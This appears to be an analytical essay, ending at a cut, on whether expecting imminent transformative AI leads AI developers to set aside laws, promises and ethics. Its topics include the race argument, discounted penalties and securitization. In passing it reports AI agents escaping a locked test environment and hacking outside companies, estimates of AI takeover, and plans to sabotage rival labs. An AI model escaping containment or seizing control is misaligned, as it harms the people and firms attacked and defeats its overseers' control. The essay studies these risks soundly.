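# How belief in imminent transformative AI changes what organizations permit themselves

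## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to transform the world within a few years. People disagree about how that expectation affects their organizations. It might lead the organizations to set aside laws, promises and ordinary ethics, or to adopt stricter limits than anyone requires. It might also make little difference to companies that would pursue money and market position anyway.

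Events in 2026 give some support to each side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, closed a case over pirated books that year with a $1.5 billion settlement. In September Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of its rival OpenAI, called in *An Alien Mind* for AI developers to slow down voluntarily. Leaders at both companies expect enormously powerful AI very soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that if AI keeps improving with added computing power "for only a year or two longer", the likely result is what he calls Powerful AI, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Pachocki has a "strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

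Pachocki draws two policies from that expectation, and they are in tension. OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement, because he thinks no lab can stay at the frontier otherwise. He also wants the whole field to be ready to slow down, because he thinks no lab has solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### The terms

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition depends on effects, so even a very capable system might not qualify if firms and governments were slow to use it. To grade such effects, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans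 at 10. AI that matched the industrial revolution would presumably be at 8 or above.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI defined by its ability to match or exceed people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Companies and forecasters define it differently. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* gives OpenAI's definition as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The forecasting firm FutureSearch defines AGI as machines that can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is much stricter. It requires a product on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of the human labor. When OpenAI released its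 model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. A forecaster who used the institute's definition could be familiar with the same model and still predict that AGI will arrive in the 2040s.

The imminence belief is the belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within a few years. It is about when the change will come and how large it will be, not whether it will be good. People who expect cures and abundance and people who expect catastrophe can both hold it, and may draw opposite conclusions about how to act. Some very worried people do not hold it, such as those who see a 10% chance of transformative AI within five years, though that chance may be ample reason for precautions.

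A limit is anything that rules out an otherwise useful act. It may be a law, a contract, a public promise, an internal policy or an ordinary moral rule. These differ mainly in who can enforce them. Courts and regulators enforce the law, and the other party to a contract can sue. An organization keeps a public promise mostly to protect its reputation. An internal policy binds only until management changes it. Moral rules, such as those against lying or exposing strangers to danger without asking them, depend on conscience and on colleagues willing to object.

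A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers require which safeguards or a halt. It is a promise to the public, but the company can amend it. Pachocki wants to turn such frameworks, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, into "widely mandated safety bars", which would give them something closer to the force of law.

A company can also escape a limit without breaking it, by rewriting a policy, reading a contract narrowly or lobbying against a bill. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Lobbying is lawful, so a count of breaches would not include it, but it bears on how willing a company is to accept restraint.

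### Who expects what, and when

The best data from inside an AI developer come from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. According to a Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the researchers asked 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults mostly the same questions in August 2026. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff and 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. The two groups rated today's AI similarly but disagreed about how fast it would improve. When the researchers entered the answers into an economic model, the median US growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% using the public's answers and 17.1% using the staff's.

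A Nobel-level discovery falls far short of an industrial revolution, so the 91% probably overstates how many of the staff hold the imminence belief in the strict sense. The growth figure is a closer measure. Their confidence may come partly from working for a company whose value depends on the forecast being roughly right. It may also come from their experience with the product, which seems to help them more than it helps others: 59% say AI cuts the time for a well-suited task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work.

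Evidence from other developers is less precise. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, have signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Signing shows concern about the pace of development, but not when the signer expects transformative AI to arrive.

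Outside experts give later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts (AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry) and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI in the institute's strict sense exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by their 25% gives a roughly one in five chance of AGI by 2039.

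The same experts still expect AI that falls short of that bar to have a large impact. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would reach level 8 on Silver's scale, the level of electricity, and another 35% that it would reach level 9 or 10. So the panel thinks something like transformative AI is more likely than not within about fifteen years, and it differs from the developers mostly on how soon.

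That distance has been shrinking, and events have already overtaken some of the panel's forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI labs. The median expert at the time gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. An unreleased OpenAI model proved one of them in September 2026. In the spring survey, the panel expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had already reached three hours and six minutes. Two cases do not show that the panel is badly calibrated, but they are a reason to be less confident in the 2050 date.

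Paul Christiano's dates are much earlier. He once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Gibbs 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). In Toronto in November 2026, he told an audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and nobody could stop them. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells 2026, *Driverless*), and he saw meaningful risk within six to 12 months. His figure for the next year was about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

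Anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover within three years at 50% must also see at least a 50% chance that AI able to carry one out will exist by then. Christiano's warning is therefore also a strong statement of the imminence belief, at least for a world that does not slow down. He concludes that the labs should stop working on better algorithms right now.

### Three questions that run together

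Whether the imminence belief is true, whether it changes what organizations do, and whether the changed conduct is justified are separate questions, but people often argue as if answering one settled the others. A false belief can change a company's conduct as much as a true one, so if the panel's later dates prove right, that will not show that developers ignored their own earlier dates. Similarly, finding that a belief led someone to break a rule does not show whether breaking it was wrong.

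Evidence from inside the labs on whether the belief is true is striking but incomplete. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every human working day (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). But people had to intervene at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, according to OpenAI's own account (Fortune, 2026).

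People who agree about the danger of AI can judge an AI company's conduct differently. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, but said he believed the company was "trying its best".

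### Four views

- On the loosening view, the imminence belief leads organizations to set limits aside. People who expect a new world shortly care less about penalties and broken trust in the old one, and almost any rule looks small beside the stakes.
- On the justification view, the stakes are real and warrant setting some limits aside. A developer that kept every rule, and so left the technology to someone less careful, might have done the greater wrong.
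- On the restraint view, the belief leads organizations to accept more limits. People who think they may be building something lethal have the strongest reason to test it, to tie their own hands and to ask governments to tie everyone's.
- On the incentives view, money, rivalry and power explain the conduct, and the belief adds little or serves as a pretext. A company in the same market with no opinion about AGI would have behaved in much the same way.

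The justification view is a moral claim and the rest are causal claims, so a person can consistently think that the belief loosens limits and that it should. Loosening and restraint can also occur together, even in one firm. A company might spend heavily on safety tests and be relaxed about copyright.

People on several sides make the race argument, which is that holding back is pointless or harmful because a worse actor will go ahead anyway. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, gave a blunt version in September 2026 when he said that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Speakers who make this argument appeal to rivalry and the size of the stakes at once, so it is hard to tell from their words alone which of the two motivates them.

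### What would count as evidence of a cause

To settle the matter, we would have to compare the same company, facing the same rivals, with and without the belief. Nobody can run that experiment, and the most direct substitute is a record of reasons from the time of the decision, such as emails, minutes or meeting notes. Explanations given later are weaker evidence, because by then people know how things turned out and who is listening. Pachocki writes that around 2017 OpenAI sought far more computing power than it had planned because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and to influence the effects of AGI. He may well be right, but he was writing nine years later, and a company that simply wanted to win would have sought the same computers. Private emails can contain rationalizations too, but they can show whether anyone mentioned the coming transformation when they chose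 to break a rule, or only cost and a competitor's lead.

Comparing firms that hold the belief with firms that don't helps show what would have happened without it. If companies that expect nothing extraordinary from AI copy books without permission just as readily, the belief is not needed to explain the copying. Clean comparisons will probably be rare, though, because people who hold the belief have reason to seek jobs at firms that share it, and those firms may also differ from others in age, wealth and how advanced their AI is.

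Another test is whether conduct changes when belief does. According to FutureSearch, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. If a developer's leaders changed their minds in the same way, the loosening view would predict more care with limits when their dates moved later and less when they moved earlier. The restraint view would predict the opposite. The incentives view would predict no change unless revenue or rivals' behavior had also changed.

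Unfortunately, the money at stake and the danger often change when forecasts do. A striking new model can shorten forecasts while raising both. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, Axios reported. A defender of the restraint view can attribute the pause to belief in imminent transformative AI, but any software company whose product had just broken into another firm's systems would have had commercial reasons to stop.

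Belief and money are also hard to separate because the belief that transformative AI is imminent can act through greed as well as through conviction. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, in a January 2026 essay, called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization would find it very difficult to restrain it at all. The prize looks that large only to someone who expects the technology to work. Someone who defends the incentives view therefore has to show that a company would have taken the same risks for an ordinary product, not only that it wanted money.

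## The case that the belief loosens limits

Expecting AGI by 2029 doesn't itself break any rule, so if that belief loosens limits, it must do so by changing how people make decisions. It might change what they think an act is worth, how much they fear the penalty, which procedures they think apply, or how they judge themselves for what they do. Critics of AI companies tend not to distinguish these, but the effects work differently, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

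### Stakes that swamp present harms

In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that preventing existential catastrophes should be a global priority. These are events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes the central calculation. Bostrom begins with what he considers a conservative estimate, which ignores space colonization and digital minds, and still puts the expected loss from such a catastrophe above 10^16 human lives. He then asks what it would be worth to cut the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, which is one in 100 million:

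10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

So a change in risk that nobody could detect is worth as much as saving 100 million people.

Reversing the same calculation gives the smallest reduction in extinction risk that would outweigh a given harm. By this calculation, an act that killed 1,000 people would do more good than harm if it cut extinction risk by more than one in ten trillion. Copying books without permission or breaking a promise to a regulator normally kills nobody, so an even smaller reduction would outweigh the harm.

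The date when transformative AI arrives affects how much any one person seems able to do about the future, though not how large that future is. In most periods, few people could seriously claim to have changed humanity's odds by one in 100 million. Someone who expects transformative AI within three years, and works at one of the few companies likely to build it, could claim that starting a training run a month early changes the odds by that much.

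In *The Hinge of History* (2021), Singer responds to Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who had argued that humanity might start to populate the galaxy this century. Singer accepts that Karnofsky could be right. But he worries, crediting the writer Phil Torres, that concentrating on extinction makes every other problem look tiny and gives people a rationale for almost anything that improves the odds of survival. He points out that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes by the communist future Marx had foreseen, although Marx never contemplated a reign of terror in his name. Singer does not accuse anyone now worried about extinction of wanting atrocities. He advises them to choose means that also help people alive today and in the near future, because those means would be worthwhile even if the present turns out not to be a turning point.

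One reader who replied to Singer on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that any moral view that ranks problems by importance is open to similar abuse. When the young Singer was campaigning for animals, the reader argued, someone could have warned him that counting billions of suffering farm animals might be used to justify genocide. This is a good reply if Singer means that the view is false. It is weaker against the claim that the view loosens limits, because people can abuse a true belief as easily as a false one. But Singer's historical examples are also weak evidence for that claim, because he does not compare the regimes he cites with others that killed on a large scale without any vision of a final age.

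The same arithmetic might also make someone who took it seriously extremely cautious. If starting the training run early raises extinction risk by one in 100 million, the expected loss is 100 million lives, and nobody can measure a change that small or tell whether the risk went up or down. The arithmetic loosens limits only when people are also confident that their own company's progress makes the world safer, and people who work at a company have obvious reasons to be confident of that. Thorstad argues that estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated. He may be right, but cutting Bostrom's result a thousandfold would still leave 100,000 lives, so better estimates probably wouldn't remove the temptation to loosen limits.

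It is much harder to show that anyone at an AI company decides this way. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promoters of AGI embrace visions in which a bright future justifies sacrifices now, and that investors and technologists present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. But the paper is theoretical and draws on statements and documents from leading figures in AGI, so it can show that people make this argument but not that anyone broke a rule because of it.

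### Penalties that arrive too late

Damages, fines and lost trust often arrive years after the conduct that caused them. A company considering a breach could estimate the cost as follows:

expected penalty = q × p × F / (1 + r)^T

Here q is the chance that the company gets caught, p is the chance that the penalty will still matter when it falls due, F is the size of the penalty, r is the yearly discount rate and T is the delay in years. Most companies can ignore p because they assume money will still be worth having in a few years, but a company that expects the world to be transformed before then might not make that assumption.

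Suppose the penalty is $1.5 billion, the size of Anthropic's settlement over pirated books, and comes four years after the breach. With a 10% discount rate and a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected cost is about $510 million if the penalty is certain to matter when it comes. If a company expects a transformation and sees only a 30% chance that the penalty will matter, the expected cost falls to about $150 million. A breach that saved $300 million would then look profitable to that company but not to one with ordinary expectations. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe what Anthropic or anyone else calculated.

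A company might set p below 1 because it fears a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect the penalty. It might also expect to become so rich that it would barely notice the payment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A payment of $1.5 billion is less than 0.1% of that. A company that expects explosive growth may also discount later costs more steeply, because money it has now could earn so much before they come due. At a discount rate of 30%, the expected penalty is only about $0.26 billion even if p is 1.

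Similar reasoning applies to breaking trust. Expected later dealings and penalties influence how people act now, an effect called the shadow of the future. If a publisher and an AI company expect to do business for twenty years, the company has a selfish reason to keep its word even when cheating would be profitable this quarter. That reason weakens if the company thinks that publishing, money, or the company itself will be unrecognizable in five years. Experimenters can test the general pattern by varying how likely a game is to continue.

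The belief can also make a company more careful. A company might think that the next few years will decide who gets to build transformative AI, and that a scandal could deprive it of government approval, key staff or access to computing power when it needs them most. Then the penalty F is much larger than a fine. In the example, a penalty of $5 billion with a 30% chance of mattering has the same expected cost, about $0.51 billion, as the original penalty when it was certain to matter. Any penalty above $5 billion would make the believing company more careful than the ordinary one. The belief also gives a company no reason to discount a penalty that comes well before any transformation, such as a court order stopping a training run next week. And if the benefit of a breach arrives as late as the penalty, a company that doubts money will matter by then has to discount both.

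So the belief should weaken the deterrent effect of slow financial penalties much more than that of fast penalties that interrupt the work. The formula also assumes that companies weigh penalties before acting. Many probably don't, and their staff may keep promises out of habit or decency.

### Declaring an emergency

Decisions about rules are often political as well as financial, even within a company. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, explains how people take an issue out of ordinary politics. Someone with authority, the "securitizing actor", presents a danger as an existential threat to something the audience wants to protect. This wins support for "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

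In this theory, declaring a threat is itself an act. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* compares it to making a promise or naming a ship, which people do by saying the words. But an attempt to securitize an issue can fail. According to an article by E-International Relations, leaders can set aside normal procedures only once the target audience accepts that the threat is real. The article adds that the theory's founders generally regarded securitization as a failure to handle an issue through normal politics.

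Buzan and his colleagues explain what happens when people accept that a threat is existential, and an accurate warning can lead people to suspend the rules as effectively as an invented one. Belief in imminent transformative AI combines the two things an emergency seems to need, grave danger and very little time. If a chief executive persuades staff that a hostile power will have superintelligence in two years, they may start to see a six-month review as optional, even though policy still requires it.

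Researchers have applied securitization theory to AI mainly by studying governments. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyzes 25 speech acts to find out what drives the framing of AI as a security issue in the United States and how that framing affects policy. It defines securitization as framing the technology in a way that justifies exceptional political and regulatory treatment. Scott Bessent's remark that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead is a clear attempt at this.

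But exceptional treatment might mean more rules for AI companies. The emergency measure is to let American companies move faster if the threat is China, but to stop them if the threat is AI itself. After Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

Alarm can also lead to fairly ordinary law. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur near each other in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. All three use the language of safety and risk, but the most influential terms in the European texts were about product certification, such as conformity assessment (checking that a product meets legal requirements). The American texts centered on managing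 risks in sectors such as education and finance, and the Chinese texts on controlling generated content. The study covers only vocabulary, so it cannot show whether officials skipped procedures in practice, but it suggests that the effects of alarm depend heavily on the institutions that respond to it.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers more directly in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI developers and AI safety organizations have used claims about an arms race and existential risk to discard established safety thresholds, especially for military AI. They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept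 in daily life. He also thought that engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide which are acceptable.

Evan Hubinger estimates a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. That is about 1% a year, or 10,000 expected deaths a year per million people, around a hundred times Starr's limit. The comparison is rough, because Hubinger was giving a personal estimate for AI as a whole and Starr was proposing a standard for one kind of power plant. Still, no regulator would license a reactor whose own safety staff gave a figure like that. Starr proposed his limit in the middle of a nuclear arms race, which counts against a simple version of the view that belief in imminent transformative AI loosens limits.

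### A mission as moral credit

People who think they are doing something very good sometimes feel entitled to do something a little bad, as if the good made up for it. In an organization, the mission can make staff feel this way before they have delivered anything.

The journalist Karen Hao gives the fullest account of this at an AI company in *Empire of AI* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 260 people who worked at or were close to OpenAI. She told Big Think that Sam Altman cultivates a "quasi-religious sense of purpose" and that the company convinces employees that the ends justify the means. She compares the company to colonial empires, which committed abuses in the name of a civilizing mission. In a passage from the book on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, she adds that empires also justified their quest for power by citing the need to compete with other empires.

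Hao at first thought talk of utopia and extinction was rhetoric that helped the companies consolidate power. While reporting, she met people whose voices trembled as they described AI going rogue within a couple of years and killing their families. She concluded that many believers are sincere, and that some had come to believe by working among colleagues who talked this way every day.

Her account only partly fits the loosening view, however. She thinks OpenAI's founders wanted from the start to replace Google as the dominant AI developer, and found a good story about why this was morally right. If so, ambition came first, and the mission made it easier to recruit people and excuse what followed. She also told Big Think that the employees most afraid of catastrophe led the initial decision to withhold the language model GPT-2. In that case, fear of AI made the company more cautious.

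In the Scientific American interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao objected to using "a tiny possibility on the far-off horizon" to justify damage happening now. AGI no longer looks like a remote possibility, but her point about moral credit still holds, since people can use a mission to excuse bad conduct whether or not it is achievable.

Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) found something similar in two essays from 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett argues that both essays imply that their writers' companies are indispensable to a good future. Altman writes that everyone's life can be better than anyone's is now, and Barkett reads this as a "moral warrant" that presents whoever builds that future as acting for humanity rather than for a firm. A close reading of two essays can't show whether employees accept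 the warrant or use it to excuse anything.

Working at a hospital or a charity can also make people feel virtuous, even if they don't expect AGI soon. So evidence of moral credit supports the loosening view only if believing AGI is near strengthens that feeling. It might, because people can accept a compromise more easily if they expect to make up for it within two years.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) shows how a nearby deadline could damage an organization before it does anything wrong. He criticizes a plan he had heard at least a dozen people seriously defend, in which the first team to build safe AGI would use it to shut down every other AGI project by force, for example by hacking competitors or destroying their hardware. People call such a drastic, world-changing step a pivotal act.

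Critch argues that merely intending to do this would harm the organization. It would have to hire people who could tolerate its hostility toward the rest of the world, and those people would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders in good faith. As the team grew, colleagues would start to distrust new hires who disagreed with the plan. Once the team had a powerful technology, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them. Rivals would learn of the intention through staff who changed jobs, and would race harder out of fear. By the end, the organization would have lost many of the people and relationships that might have kept it from acting rashly.

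This is a prediction, and Critch noted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the philosophy he was attacking. He did not object to humanity preparing ways to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, as long as AGI developers did not plan it. He thought that a lab with alarming new capabilities should show them to neutral outsiders, who could help to regulate. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, recommends spreading any major change of course across many people and institutions. A company could suffer a milder form of the same damage without planning any sabotage, if its staff came to believe that only they could be trusted with AGI.

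### What insiders say

Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of something close to this when he resigned. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to Nolan, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well and are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible.

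His evidence is more limited than the public reaction might suggest. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about the future because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in oversight. He also said that paranoia about OpenAI and China, which sometimes felt excessive, helped to justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

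Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said. But he had worked there for only four months, so he had seen little of how the company behaves over time. His comparison also creates a problem for the loosening view, because if people who have absorbed the stakes race as hard as people who haven't, the belief may not be what makes them race.

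In his reply, Hubinger went further than Coxon by writing that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to" have one. He still defended the company's efforts. Both men could be right, since a company may do its best and still not do enough to make its work acceptable. Huamani reported that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

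The limit at issue between the two men is the ordinary moral rule against exposing strangers to grave danger without their consent. Neither described a broken law or contract. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, said companies keep building despite that danger because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. The second reason is a version of the race argument. Marks was speaking only for himself and did not say how much each reason contributes.

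The computer scientist Cal Newport has tried to rule out commercial incentives as the explanation for risky AI development. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the real danger comes from AI agents that run for days with hacking tools and little or no supervision. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could stop developing these agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, and guesses that they continue because they believe in technological salvation. If he were right about the revenue, that would be strong evidence against the incentives view. But there are commercial and safety reasons for at least some of this work, since agents that can work for days without supervision are commercially valuable, and companies test hacking skills partly to find out how dangerous their models are.

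### What the view predicts

If companies loosen their limits because penalties are delayed, those that expect AGI soon should be most relaxed about rules that take years to enforce, such as copyright. They should remain careful about anything that could stop their work next week, such as a court order or the loss of a chip supplier. A start-up running out of cash might behave the same way, so the useful comparison is with companies that have similar finances but expect AGI later.

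If organizations loosen limits because they believe the stakes are vast, we should expect them to loosen the limits that slow AI development, including restrictions on data and computing power and requirements for testing time. If they do so because they feel their mission has earned them moral credit, the loosening would probably spread further, to matters unrelated to the mission, such as how a company treats contractors or departing staff.

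If securitization is at work, internal records should show leaders moving decisions into smaller groups and treating ordinary review as something for calmer times.

The view also predicts that, within a company, the people who expect AGI soonest will usually be the ones pressing to set limits aside. Marks says that senior staff at AI developers are the most worried, but they often also have the most shares and authority, so their conduct alone is weak evidence. Disputes between colleagues of similar rank would be more informative. If those who expect AGI soonest usually defend the limit, as Coxon did, that would count heavily against the view.

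## The case that extraordinary stakes justify extraordinary measures

An organization that loosens its limits because it expects AGI soon might be right to do so. Most people think an ambulance driver may run a red light, and they don't take this as a sign that the driver has stopped caring about traffic law. People who defend loosening the limits see building AGI as a similar case with far more at stake.

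### The race argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a long forecast of the next decade of AI. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, thought China was still in contention, and warned that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote this passage as the essence of a view they reject. With slight changes, their reconstruction of it has four premises:

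1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first will gain decisive power over everyone else.
3. A worse actor is also racing to build it.
4. Holding back would hand that actor the prize.

If all four claims are true, the better actor has a strong reason not to hold back, and any limit that slows it down needs a very good justification.

A country could accept this argument purely out of self-interest. But self-interest doesn't justify breaking a law or a promise, so a company that wants to excuse doing so must make the stronger claim that its own victory would be much better for the world.

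Officials usually give shorter versions of this argument. Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead, and added, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, was more explicit about the risks, saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *The AI Race Isn’t Real* by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026).

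Taken literally, "nothing else matters" would excuse anything, including measures that make defeat more likely. The four premises support much less than that.

### How soon, and how decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for the sake of argument that AGI could come soon. Someone who accepts the expert panel's median estimate of 2050 will feel less urgency, though a government might still want to prepare for a one in five chance of AGI arriving by 2039.

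A near date for AGI also means that fewer measures can take effect in time to help. If AGI is two years away, waiving the environmental review of a power plant that will open in five years will not help anyone build it first. Believing that AGI is imminent should therefore strengthen the case for measures that work quickly and weaken the case for slow ones, but advocates often use it to justify both.

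The claim about decisive power is more doubtful. Bostrom calls such power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might give this advantage over a rival with today's systems, but they doubt it would over a rival only slightly behind. The leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one, and a rival that saw the gap growing could steal the leading model, sabotage the data center or even bomb it.

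Leads in AI have tended to be short. Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Competitors could still see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If that is typical, a country that gives up safety rules for a few months' lead will still be without those rules after the lead is gone.

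Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries and firms have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, public access to models and staff who change jobs, whereas those industries depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down.

Recursive self-improvement is the best reply to all of this. Suppose the amount of useful research an AI developer's systems can do doubles every T months. A lead of L months then gives the leader an advantage of:

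2^(L/T)

If research capacity doubles every year, a six-month lead gives the leader about 1.4 times the follower's capacity. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead gives it 64 times the follower's capacity. The follower may enter the same cycle six months later, but it doesn't close the gap until the leader's growth slows.

Arbel and Tokson expect growth to slow, because diminishing returns are normal in technology and because chips, factories and electricity will become the bottlenecks. They may be right, but they were writing in May 2026, before OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". That announcement makes a feedback loop more plausible, though it doesn't settle how quickly the loop would accelerate progress.

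Even a rapid loop of AI self-improvement gives nobody decisive power unless somebody stays in control of the AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very rapid self-improvement makes loss of control more likely, so the winner of a race would be least likely to keep control when winning would bring the most power. I think this is the most serious problem for the race argument.

 

Hegseth's trade-off, for instance, makes sense only if an imperfectly aligned system would still do what the Pentagon wanted.

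### Is a worse actor racing?

This argument assumes both that the rival is worse and that it is racing. Many people will accept that a democracy would be a safer owner of AGI than a one-party state. Arbel and Tokson quote J.D. Vance, the US vice president, warning that Americans who paused for safety could find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." But the comparison relies on elections, courts and a free press, and a few people with a decisive advantage over everyone else might be able to ignore all of those. The argument is weaker still when a company makes it about a domestic competitor, since both firms answer to the same government.

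There was little evidence in 2025 that China was racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the claim. A defender can reply that a government would hide such a project, and that China could win without declaring a race if its companies kept developing AI.

Bessent's own statements do not show that China is about to overtake the United States. Curtis wrote in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* that Bessent put the American lead at just three to six months. In May 2026 Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", according to IANS's *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*. If the lead is at least three months, American developers could spend several weeks on extra safety tests and still be ahead. The best objection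 is that nobody can measure the lead that precisely, and that a single theft could wipe it out.

Two months after saying the Chinese wouldn't pause, Bessent described a new dialogue with China on superintelligence. The two governments had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue falls well short of an agreement to slow down, and President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Still, the dialogue is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's conduct is fixed.

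### Does holding back hand over the prize?

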